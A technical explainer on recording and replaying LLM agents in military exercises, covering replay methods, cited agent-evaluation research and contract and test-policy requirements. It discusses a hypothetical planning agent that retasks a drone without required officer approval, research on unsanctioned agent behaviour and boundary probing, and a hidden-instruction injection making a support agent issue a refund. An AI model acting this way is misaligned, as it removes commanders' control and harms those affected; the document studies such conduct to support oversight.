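# Recording AI agents in military field trials so that their behavior can be replayed

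## Field trials of AI agents and what it means to replay one

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call outside functions, receive the results and continue. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In 2026 the US Army and NATO tried out agents, and simpler tools built on the same kind of model, in exercises, experiments and wargames. When an agent does something unexpected in the field, the testers cannot repeat the trial exactly, but they can replay the agent if they recorded enough. Replaying an agent means reconstructing what the model received and produced at each step. Testers do this either by reading through the record, which is everything they captured for that purpose, or by running parts of the system again on recorded material.

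### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop of Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. A planning agent in a command vehicle has different tools but uses the same loop.

The harness, which is the software around the model, first builds the context, meaning the whole input the model receives at one call (Bolin calls this the "prompt"). The system instructions, a standing text that sets out the model's role and rules, are near the top. Next to them are the tool definitions, which give the name, description and parameters of each outside function. Codex adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and another about the machine it is running on. The user's request comes last.

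The context may also include text relevant to the task, retrieved from files or databases. Anthropic describes two ways to retrieve it. The harness can look it up before calling the model, or the agent can keep only file paths and stored queries and use its tools to load the contents when it needs them. A planning agent could get a map overlay or a list of available drones either way.

Software first turns this text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software draws one, and this repeats until the output is complete. Because of this draw, the same context can lead to different outputs. Software then turns the output tokens back into text.

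That output is either an answer to the user or a tool call, a request to run one of the outside functions. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a file named README.md. The model can't open the file itself, so it outputs a request to run a command that prints it. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the tool result to the context, and calls the model again with the longer context. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. The whole sequence is one turn, which can contain many model calls and, Bolin notes, could include hundreds of tool calls.

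Codex sends the accumulated history again at every call and does not rely on the server to hold it from one request to the next. So each decision has its own context, and a rule or a report that is missing from that context can play no part in the decision, even if every officer in the tent knows it. (What the model learned in training is the exception, but training won't have told it which drone is low on fuel.)

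Each new context usually begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the last context of a session is a fair history of the whole session unless compaction has occurred. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. When a session approaches that limit, the harness compacts the history by replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. After compaction, the model acts on the shorter version, so anyone who wants to explain its next action needs both that version and the original. The full ordered sequence of contexts, model outputs and tool results in one session is called the trajectory.

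### Out of the laboratory

The statute that establishes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in the text published by GovInfo, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users in combat. Armies used other names for much of what they did with AI in 2026, such as exercise, experiment or training rotation. All of these differ from a laboratory test in how much control the tester has over the input. A laboratory tester writes the cases and can restart the same case from the same point. In the field, the input comes from live feeds and from officers under time pressure, and each message depends on how the staff responded to the last one.

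Project Convergence Capstone 6, a US Army experiment at Fort Irwin in the California desert in July 2026, is an example. About 10,000 participants tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. In DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, Colonel Shaun Conlin explained that earlier experiments had been strictly controlled and sometimes gave too little feedback on whether a new system could withstand actual combat operations, so this one allowed more "free play". Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division planned to fight for nine continuous days on its new command network, and that some soldiers had trouble with connections and overheating. Weak connections can also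 leave gaps in the record of a trial.

Some of the traffic on such a network is simulated. At Capstone 6, a simulation team generated messages for units that were not there, including the division's sister divisions, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Testers could in principle resend these messages, but they could not get the same staff to react to them as if for the first time.

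COA-GPT, one of the systems at Fort Irwin, is a planning platform that drafts courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes leaders drawing on a shared map to direct "agentic AI". The laboratory says it aims to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

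At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, staff in an operations center in Agadir used Maven, a Palantir system that searches battlefield data and helps decide what to target. Maven's interface relied on Anthropic's model Claude, according to unnamed military and industry sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, a US officer, told CBS that one decision took three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A human approved the target in that drill.

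The most detailed account comes from three captains of the 101st Airborne Division, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who wrote for the Modern War Institute about a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which they date only as recent. Their brigade staff used AI tools to extract tasks from higher headquarters' orders and to draft its own. In one case a planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a transcription tool ran, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order. The brigade produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. The drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, control measures that did not exist and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, all of which the section chiefs caught. The captains describe drafting tools with a human at every step, used in a connected, unclassified setting,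 which is an easier case than an agent that can task a drone over a failing link.

NATO has gone further toward agents, though in a wargame, where no aircraft had to move. Forces News reported in November 2026 (*Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*) that an AI agent recommended where to move an airborne radar aircraft to keep it safe from a Russian bomber and a destroyer. The scenario was set in the High North in 2030.

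None of these accounts describes what the organizers kept of the AI systems' inputs and outputs. The DVIDS article on Capstone 6 comes closest. Over 100 operational assessors collected quantitative and qualitative data there and passed it on for analysis, but the article doesn't mention contexts, model outputs or tool results. At Fort Polk, the drafting tool worked from a transcript of the planner's speech, but the captains don't say whether anyone kept the transcript or the tool's other inputs. These omissions are weak evidence about actual practice, because press releases and news reports seldom cover logging and the organizers may have kept much more than they disclosed.

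### An invented trial

In a hypothetical trial, a brigade staff plans drone reconnaissance with an agent that runs on a server mounted in a vehicle. The staff opens 40 sessions a day, each with 60 model calls, for a total of 2,400 calls a day. The agent can look up which drones are available, propose where to send them, and give a drone a new task through a tool call. An officer is supposed to approve each new task first, but once during the trial the agent retasks a drone without waiting for approval.

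### Performance and disposition

Whether the plan worked is a question about performance. The staff in the invented trial could answer it without knowing anything about contexts, by comparing the plan with what the drones found and checking how long the work took. The three minutes in Morocco, the 23 hours at Fort Polk, and a count of errors in a draft order are all performance figures.

An agent's tendency to act without approval is part of its disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations. Researchers mostly call this propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system tends to do, its propensities, from what it can do, its capabilities. An agent can easily do well on one and badly on the other. The drone that the invented agent moved without permission may have found what the brigade was looking for, in which case the incident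 would improve the performance figures.

A laboratory can build its test around this distinction. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the model safe tools and harmful ones, which are mock-ups of dangerous capabilities, and either kind can complete the task. If the model picks a harmful tool, a safe one could also have done the job. Further messages then pressure the model to finish. A field trial is not designed this way, so whoever investigates the drone incident has to find out afterwards whether the agent had a permitted option at that moment. For instance, they would need to check whether the tool for requesting approval was among the tool definitions at that call, and whether that tool's last result was an answer or an error message.

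Suppose a log records only that an agent retasked a drone with no approval on file. Several quite different events could explain this entry. The system instructions may have stated the approval rule plainly, and the model violated it. A compaction twenty calls earlier may have dropped the rule. An officer may have typed "yes, go ahead" about a different drone, or a tool may have returned the status "approved" by mistake. The first case is the most worrying for anyone assessing the agent's disposition. The others point to faults in the harness, in how the staff and the agent exchanged messages, or in another system. Telling these cases apart requires the context of that call and the calls that led up to it.

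Keeping only the parts of the context that look relevant, such as the rule and the last few messages, is risky because other parts may also affect what the agent does. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured unsanctioned behavior in 23 language models across 11 test environments while varying 12 features of the situation. Six features were strategic (roughly, the kind a calculating agent would have reason to respond to) and six were not. Both groups contributed about equally to explaining what the models did. On that finding, a tester who kept only the apparent reasons for an action would lose about half of the explanation.

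The wording of a prompt alone can greatly affect an agent's behavior. *Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a small pilot of 80 runs in which the experimenters reworded the agents' prompts without changing the meaning. One model probed the boundaries of its environment in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run before the rewording and in 0.0 to 0.1 after it. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under the other. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten runs, and the models were small. Still, asking for an instruction is similar to waiting for approval, and a record that contains only a paraphrase of the system instructions would be of little use for explaining either behavior.

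*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how far AI assistants leave people in control, supports the same conclusion with more data. Its robustness study ran 600 test cases on nine models under different system instructions. Of six behaviors, deferring important decisions to the user varied most with the instructions. The gap between instructions to support the user's autonomy and a contrasting "direct" set averaged 30.1 percentage points and was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 51.4. These assistants were answering users, not working with drones or staff, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, this behavior is the closest in this literature to what went wrong in the invented trial.

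Adding instructions does not reliably improve an agent's behavior either. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) held the model fixed and varied only the context. Giving the context a clearer structure brought the largest gain. Adding more controls then raised the context's rating from 8.08 to 8.68, but the score for the agents' behavior fell from 5.49 to 5.16, possibly because the controls made the agents too cautious. A unit that tightens its system instructions halfway through a trial changes the conditions of the trial and needs to keep both versions on file.

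The same experiments suggest that agents have stable dispositions to measure, even though their behavior depends heavily on context. In *Read and Ignore*, each model's characteristic habits appeared under every rewording, although the rates changed. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the system instructions shifted the scores, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained. An estimate of a disposition still means little without the conditions under which it was made. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that where those conditions keep changing, evaluations based on historical data can become outdated. A commander who reads last month's trial results therefore needs to know the conditions the agent was working under at the time.

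The rate of unapproved retasking should be measured against the number of times the agent had a retasking ready, no approval yet, and the means to go ahead anyway. Dividing one incident by a day's 2,400 model calls gives a misleadingly low rate, because in most of those calls the agent was reading a drone list or drafting a message and had no retasking to do. If it had 800 chances to go ahead without approval, the incident was rare, but if it had three, it went ahead in a third of them. Testers can find those chances only in the contexts, including the contexts of uneventful calls in which the agent waited as it should.

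## Choosing the kind of replay before the trial

Testers can replay an agent in four ways. In playback, they read the record in order and run no software. In re-execution, they run the harness again and feed it the recorded model outputs and tool results. In resampling, they give the model the same recorded context many times and count how often it takes each action. In edited replay, they change one item in a recorded context or tool result and let the agent continue from there. The table lists the four in order of how much they require. Testers can seldom recover material they didn't record during a trial, so they have to choose the kind of replay before the first session.

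| Kind | Question it answers | What testers must have recorded | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Every action and tool result, in order | Whether the agent would do it again, or what prompted it |
| Re-execution | How did the harness get from one step to the next, and what context did it build each time? | The same, plus the harness code, its configuration, the starting state and every outside input, including officers' messages and clock times | What the model would do on another draw, because its outputs come from the record |
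| Resampling | How often does the agent act this way in exactly this context? | The full context of the call, the sampling settings, and which model ran (testers also need access to that model) | Which part of the context mattered, or how the agent acts in other contexts |
| Edited replay | Would the agent have acted differently if one item had been different? | Everything resampling needs, with the item to be changed clearly marked off; to go past one call, also working or simulated tools | How the staff and the live feeds would have responded to the different action |

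The order is only approximate. For instance, resampling a single call requires the model but not the harness, as long as someone stored the context.

### Notation for a session

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, breaks a trajectory down into a starting context, alternating actions and results, and an outcome:

$$s_0 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to \cdots \to a_n \to o_n \to y$$

The context at the start is $s_0$, and $s_k$ is the exact context at step $k$. At that step the model takes action $a_k$, such as a tool call, and $o_k$ is the tool's result. The outcome $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 that the tester assigns by a rule. A session in the invented trial has 60 steps, and $y$ could be 1 if the agent retasked a drone without approval and 0 if it didn't.

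In these symbols, the model's random draw at step $k$ is

$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model with its sampling settings. Playback needs only the pairs $(a_k, o_k)$, because it only shows the tester which action came next and what it returned. To resample step $k$, the tester draws new actions from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, which requires $s_k$ in full. If the recorded $s_k$ is missing a paragraph, the new actions come from a different distribution, and the recorded actions and results don't show how different it is.

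The pairs usually aren't enough to rebuild $s_k$ either, because they leave out officers' messages, compacted history and documents the harness retrieved. Suppose the invented agent retasks the drone at call 38. A log of tool calls and results would be enough to play the session back, but it would omit an officer's "yes, go ahead" about another drone, which would be in $s_{38}$.

### How far playback goes

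*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents with five replay modes. Three of them only play back the record without rerunning anything, and they work on every recording, even a poor one. The other two run the agent's program again and have further conditions. For example, if the recorder captured a run from inside another program, it has no command to start that run with, so the main re-execution mode rejects the recording.

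Playback is weaker at finding causes. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harmful tool call is easy to find in the transcript, but it only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Shah puts the best accuracy of language-model judges at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure. People seem to do better, or at least they agree with each other. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently marked the earliest step at fault in each of 536 failed runs, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them.

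### Re-execution from stored responses

A model may give a different output when it receives the same context again, so re-execution uses stored responses instead of calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) explains how ActiveGraph, a software framework for running agents, does this. During the original run, ActiveGraph computes a hash for each request to the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes. The hash covers the system message, the user messages, the model's identifier, the tool definitions and the required output format. ActiveGraph stores the model's response under that hash, and stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

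During replay, the agent's code runs again and rebuilds its requests. ActiveGraph hashes each request, finds the stored response with the same hash and returns it without calling the model. The run comes out the same every time as long as the surrounding code is deterministic. Nakajima therefore forbids that code to read the clock or generate random numbers, and has it take those values from the log instead. A harness that read the clock to put the current time in the system instructions would produce a new hash at every call and never find a stored response.

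A changed prompt has the same effect. If a tester rewords the approval rule and replays the session, the first request containing the new wording has no stored response. In ActiveGraph's permissive mode, the default for loading a run, the framework then calls the model and adds the new response to the new run's log. If that response differs from the old one, later requests that include it will have no stored responses either. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the replay with the record event by event and stops with an error at the first difference. Strict mode is safer for an incident inquiry, because in permissive mode a tester could mistake a new decision for the recorded one. NovaFabric also stops by default when a call has no recorded response, and when the replay ends with a recorded response unused.

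A hash of the tool's name and arguments is the same for repeated requests, even when the answers should differ. In drone planning, an agent that checks drone 4's fuel at 10:00 and again at 10:20 makes the same request twice but should get two different answers. Two other systems handle this by tracking the order of requests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) answers the third call to a given function with that function's third recorded response, and Luan and colleagues check both the content of a request and its position in the run.

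Nakajima's demonstration uses an agent that researches three companies for an investor. Two runs produced identical logs of 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Both runs used prepared model and tool responses, so the demonstration shows that the code around the model repeats exactly, but it doesn't test a recording of a live model.

The record must contain the tool results themselves. At its lower recording levels, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tool results. A hash can confirm that a result is genuine, but the software can't recover the result from it, so it would have no list of drones to return if the agent asked for one during replay.

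Re-execution could also do damage. If a request has no stored response and the software sends it to the real tool, a replay in an office could move a drone. NovaFabric sorts tool calls that have no stored response by whether they change anything outside the replay, and runs the riskier ones only if the operator has explicitly permitted them. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a unit should run replays on a machine with no connection to its drones.

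Returning every response from the record makes it impossible to test a fix to a tool, because the tool never runs. Chawla and Koul built six simulated incidents in which a tool lacked a safety check. In one, a trading agent confused an amount of money with a number of shares and sold about 190 times too much. When they returned every response from the record, their test failed whether or not the tool had the check. They then took the model's first output from the record and ran the tool live, which they call cut-point replay. In all six incidents, the test failed without the check and passed with it. They wrote the incidents and the tests together and simulated the model, so the result shows that the method works but is little evidence of how many real faults it would catch. The brigade in the invented trial could use it to test a new approval check by sending the recorded tool call from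 call 38 to the repaired tool, connected to a simulated drone.

### Replaying up to a chosen step

*Repair or Resample?* combines re-execution with a live continuation. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, a logging system for agents that work together on a task. In snapshot mode, SymTrace intercepts every model request and response and every tool call and result, without altering how the agents run. It stores these in order and records their dependencies, along with the task, the starting state and the configuration. In replay mode, it restarts the agents and compares each request with the stored one. If they match, it returns the recorded result; otherwise, it ends the replay. At a step the tester chose in advance, SymTrace stops supplying recorded results and the agents continue live, with an added instruction if the tester wants one.

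Luan and colleagues ran three agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They replayed each failed run three times from the step at fault and reran it three times from the beginning. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of the replays and 68.0% of the full reruns. It recurred in all three replays in 52.4% of cases, and in all three full reruns in 41.4%. They used a language model to judge whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgments found five errors, all of them missed recurrences.

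Replay gained only about 13 percentage points overall, mainly because most failures happened early. In 71% of cases, replay had just two or three recorded steps to reuse. With nine or more, its advantage rose to 25.7 points. A retasking at call 38 would follow many recorded steps, so replay should help more there than the average suggests, although the tasks and agents tested were very different.

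Running an agent again may not reproduce what it did the first time. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, including temperature zero, which is meant to minimize randomness. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. If a unit investigating an incident reruns the drone session and sees the agent wait for approval, it has therefore learned very little about why the agent didn't wait the first time.

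They also tried to repair the failures. Up to three full reruns repaired 6.9% of them. A single replay that stopped at a suspicious step and gave the agent a hint about the problem repaired 20.2%, while a single replay from a random step, without a hint, repaired only 3.7%. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from finding the right step and how much from the hint. These figures all come from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

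SymTrace's guarantee holds only until the agents go live. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run, but in the replay the site returned a "too many requests" error. Replaying a stored message that a write succeeded also doesn't recreate the written data. If the invented agent moved a drone at call 20 and testers let it continue live from call 38, they must first put the simulated drone where call 20 left it.

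### When the agent asks something new

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so any difference may come from the agent or from changed data. If the brigade reran Tuesday's session on Friday, the drones would be elsewhere and the agent should plan differently. In a controlled replay, the tester freezes the environment or sets a rule for how tools respond.

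The simplest such rule is a fixed list, in which the first call gets the first recorded result, the second call gets the second, and so on. This works only while the agent makes the same calls in the same order. If the recorded agent requested drone 4's fuel level and the new one requests drone 7's, the list either has no answer or gives drone 4's fuel level as drone 7's. Testers therefore need a rule for unmatched calls, such as stopping the replay or passing the call to a simulator.

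Khatchadourian's experiments suggest that unmatched calls would be common. He analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on two kinds of invented financial case, transaction alerts and faulty data, and counted the cases in which all repeated runs agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the faulty-data cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On the transaction alerts, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence more often than its decision, on 92% of cases versus 86%. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated both on all 50 alerts, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the model and the task.

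These percentages need some care because Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, and more runs give more chances to disagree. If a model chooses one answer with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. His software also filled in a default decision when it couldn't read the model's answer, and didn't mark that it had done so. Some of the logs had lost their tool results, so he couldn't check whether the evidence supported the agents' conclusions.

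*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up with newer models and fuller logs, found the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 handled each case three times. On average, 94 to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52% followed the most common path when the comparison included tool arguments and results as well as tool names. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order every time but worded one search differently between runs. One wording found nothing, and the other found an entry summarizing 50 earlier cases. A fixed list of recorded results would have hidden that difference by returning the old result for the new search.

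Runs diverge even faster after a deliberate edit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen at its first step and compared the new run with the original. The agent's action at the next step was the same in only 28% of pairs. After such an edit, recorded tool results would soon be useless to the agent.

### Which kind would settle the drone incident

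The unapproved retasking could have been a fluke, a habit or a reaction to one document in the context. Playback should come first, because it might reveal a faulty tool result that explains the retasking. Otherwise, playback won't show which of the three explanations is right, and neither will re-execution, because it would return the same recorded retasking every time.

Resampling can show whether an incident was a fluke. If testers give the model $s_{38}$ another 100 times and it retasks the drone without approval in two of them, the incident was a rare draw. If it does so in 90, something in that context or in the model strongly favors the action. Testers could call the action a habit only if the rate was also high at other recorded moments when the agent had a different retasking ready and no approval.

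For the document, they need edited replay. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) compares decisions at a single point instead of letting the edited run continue. In the notation above, the tester edits $s_k$ to get $\tilde{s}_k$ and draws $N$ actions from each:

$$a_k^{(r)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k), \qquad \tilde{a}_k^{(r)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_k), \qquad r = 1, \dots, N$$

Each draw stops at the agent's next action, so it needs no new tool results. Suppose the invented agent retasks the drone in 90 of 100 draws when the context includes a certain order from headquarters. If it does so in only 5 of 100 draws without the order, the order accounts for most of the retasking. If it does so in 88, the testers should look for another cause.

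One of the DFAH-Bench experiments shows how large such an effect can be. A separate model had to approve or refuse a customer's request under an expired referral offer. It approved 18 of 20 such requests when its input included the agent's stated reasons, and 1 of 20 when Khatchadourian removed them. He cautions that removing the reasons also shortened the input. The brigade's testers would therefore do better to replace the order with one of similar length that doesn't urge speed than to delete it.

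The testers also have to choose which call to resample. If the agent announced at call 37 that it would move the drone, that announcement is part of $s_{38}$, so the agent would retask the drone in nearly every resample of call 38, even if the announcement was a fluke. Shah's remedy is to resample each step in turn, let the agent continue from there, and find the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome. This requires the full context of every call leading up to the incident, and tools or a simulator that can respond to whatever the agent requests next.

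## Writing the recording requirement into the test plan and contract

To resample the agent's decision at call 38, testers need the exact context of that call and access to the model that made it. A contractor may control both. If the contract doesn't mention them, the testers may learn after the trial that the contractor didn't keep them or won't share them. US defense documents on testing AI help with part of this problem, but an agent that plans with a language model can fall outside their scope.

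### What US test documents ask for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. It requires the test team to document "unexpected or emergent behavior" and test organizations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. Test plans must also identify how the inputs or outputs of AI components changed over time "through data and model versioning". A brigade could meet all these requirements and still be unable to replay anything. A written note that the agent retasked a drone without approval would count as documentation, and a version number would identify the model, but neither would contain the context of call 38.

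The manual's guidance on access is stronger. It tells test organizations to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's computing environment, datasets, training methods and models, including the trained parameters. It also lists software emulations and interface control documents, which specify how parts of a system connect. Testers could use these to build the simulated drone tools needed for edited replay.

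However, paragraph 1.1.b states that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update it when test procedures for these mature. For now the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as an image classifier does. (Oddly, it also tells planners to account for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative AI.)

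The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) comes closer to recommending a record of decisions. It recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools inside the system that capture its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reaches decisions. Testers can then tell whether a problem came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, poor training data or a faulty sensor. For a language-model agent, a record of contexts, outputs and tool results would serve much of the same purpose. The guidebook warns that the volume of data "may be overwhelming" and that the instrumentation may still not explain AI components. It also states that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking, and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI.

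The guidebook covers systems that act "physically in the real world in some way" and leaves out "human decision aids that do not physically act". An agent that only drafts reconnaissance plans for an officer to issue is clearly a decision aid. The invented agent is harder to place because it can move a drone with a tool call. A tester could argue that this counts as acting physically, and a contractor could reply that the drone is the autonomous system and the agent is planning software for the staff. Even if the tester is right, the guidebook only recommends practices and says it isn't a directive. A planning agent can therefore be excluded from the manual for using generative AI and from the guidebook for giving advice.

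The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that expanded diagnostic information, including data from instrumented decision algorithms, will be available only if the contract provides for it. It explains that testers need this information because they can't extrapolate from one test to other conditions unless they can assess whether the system decided "for the right reasons". The guidebook also discusses generative AI, but that discussion is less useful here because it describes the testing as "still in its infancy as a discipline" and leaves fuller treatment to later releases.

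It also lists faults that such instrumentation should help distinguish, including flawed decision algorithms, inaccurate input, flawed integration and problems between human and machine. Together, these four cover the possible explanations of the drone incident.

The guidebook's idea of traceability is less useful for an incident inquiry. It means being able to reconstruct how a machine-learning algorithm came to behave as it does, and the main evidence is a "model card" and a "data card", short documents about the model and its training data. These describe how the developer made the model, but not what the harness gave it on a particular day.

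The department does not appear to have replaced any of these documents in the first half of 2026, though the evidence is thin. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no new edition of the February guidebook between its publication and April 2026, but the log is incomplete, since it omits the September guidebook. In July 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still presented the instruction that Manual 5000.101 implements. The department issued a new test manual in February 2026 under its new name, the US Department of War, but that manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), is about cyber testing. According to the change log, a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older system for approving military requirements in January 2026, so a requirement template written for the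 old system may need revising.

### British and Australian rules

British policy covers the invented agent more clearly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) names decision-support tools for developing courses of action and for allocating tasks among crewed and uncrewed forces. Its chart of AI techniques includes large language models. In a 2025 report, the ministry calls JSP 936 its "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

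JSP 936 distinguishes "must", which is compulsory, from "should", which is good practice. All data that influences an AI's output must be under configuration control, so that the ministry knows which version was in use. Because this rule appears among paragraphs on machine-learning data, a contractor could reasonably read it as covering only training data. But system instructions and retrieved documents also influence the output, so a tester has some basis for applying the rule to them. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. An unapproved retasking could well trigger such a review, but no clause requires the log of inputs and outputs that the reviewers would need. Contracts "should", but need not, consider access to data, algorithms and models.

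The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to all AI that the department uses, including frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). It requires the relationship between inputs and outputs to be traceable, and its control measures include testing and post-incident reviews, but it has no explicit logging clause either. A tester in either country can still argue that a duty to review or trace implies a duty to record, because an output can't be traced to an input that wasn't kept, but putting the duty in the contract would be safer.

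### Who writes the requirement, and when

The people who will run the replays should write the requirement, and they should finish it before the government asks companies for proposals. After the contract is signed, a recorder becomes a change that the contractor can charge for, and the harness may already be hard to modify. The US Department of Defense manual supports this timing by telling the test team to inform program requirements, requests for proposals and contracts. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that revised test policies require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies. For the invented trial, the work could go in this order:

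1. **Test strategy.** The test team lists the questions it would need to answer after an incident, and chooses the kinds of replay that can answer them. For an unapproved retasking these are resampling and edited replay, with playback first.
2. **Request for proposals.** The team lists the items to record, the rights it needs and the conditions for failure, so that bidders can price them. The February guidebook suggests that testers also estimate what it would cost, in money and time, not to obtain particular data rights.
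3. **Contract.** The program manager and the contracting officer turn the list into binding terms.
4. **Detailed test plan.** The team names the model version, the storage, the computers for later reruns and the person who takes custody of the record each day.
5. **Readiness review.** The contractor hands over the record of a rehearsal session, and the testers replay part of it before the trial begins. The manual already requires readiness reviews, so the only addition is the replay.

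The manual applies only to systems that the department acquires, and a brigade that borrows a prototype for an exercise may have no acquisition program. In that case, the brigade's test officer should write the recording requirement into whatever agreement lets the company take part.

### What the contract must secure

The contract has to secure each context as the model received it and each output as the model produced it. A transcript from the user interface is not enough, because it may omit the system instructions, the tool definitions and any compaction. The testers also need to be able to open the record without the contractor's software. Otherwise, they depend on the contractor to investigate its own product.

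Testers also need either the model files or a frozen version of the model that the vendor promises to keep available. A product name isn't enough, because a vendor may update a model without changing its name. Testers also need a fixed version of the harness code and configuration.

The contract should state how many model calls the testers can make when they rerun the model after the trial. Suppose they look for the origin of the drone incident by resampling each of the first 38 calls 100 times, letting the agent continue through call 38 each time. That takes 100 × (38 + 37 + … + 1) = 74,100 model calls, as many as the brigade makes in 31 days. If the license covered only the days of the trial, or allowed only a few calls for "troubleshooting", the testers would have to stop early.

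Independent testers need their own access. The manual's access terms are meant to let testers check the developer's performance results, so they emphasize training data and training methods, neither of which is needed for a replay. If a program can't get everything and its priority is incident inquiry, it should give up the training data before the contexts.

Contractors can fairly object to some of this, because system instructions and harness code can be valuable intellectual property. JSP 936 accepts that there may be well-founded reasons to withhold full visibility, and recommends finding another way to gain sufficient understanding. For example, the independent testers could sign a confidentiality agreement or work with the protected material on a sealed machine. Either would protect the contractor without letting it decide which parts of an incident the testers may see.

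The terms must also bind subcontractors. For Maven, Palantir reportedly supplied the interface and Anthropic the model. In such an arrangement, a contract with the interface supplier doesn't by itself oblige the model supplier to keep an old version running.

### Government hardware or the vendor's servers

In the invented trial, the model runs on the vehicle's server. A unit with a reliable link could instead use a model hosted by the vendor, but its contract would then have to cover more.

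| | Model on government hardware | Model hosted by its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the context | Testers can record at the harness and at the model server | Testers can record what the harness sends, but not what the vendor adds or removes afterwards |
| Freezing the version | Testers keep the model files and can verify that they haven't changed | Testers rely on the vendor's promise |
| Rerunning later | Possible while the license lasts and suitable hardware is available | Possible until the vendor retires the version or closes the account |
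| Holding the logs | The government, unless a contractor administers the server | Each side may hold its own logs and delete them on its own schedule |

A unit can keep a good record even when a vendor hosts the model. If the harness sends the whole history with every call, as Codex does, the unit can store each request and response as it passes. If the vendor's server holds the history between calls, each request may contain only the newest message, and the unit's log will lack most of the context. A vendor may also withhold part of the output, such as the model's reasoning.

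Even when the agent runs on government hardware, the vendor may own the model files and require their deletion when the license ends. A rerun in a rear data center may also use different processors from those in the vehicle. JSP 936 requires testers to analyze such differences when they demonstrate an AI's performance on anything other than the final operational system, and they should do the same for a replay.

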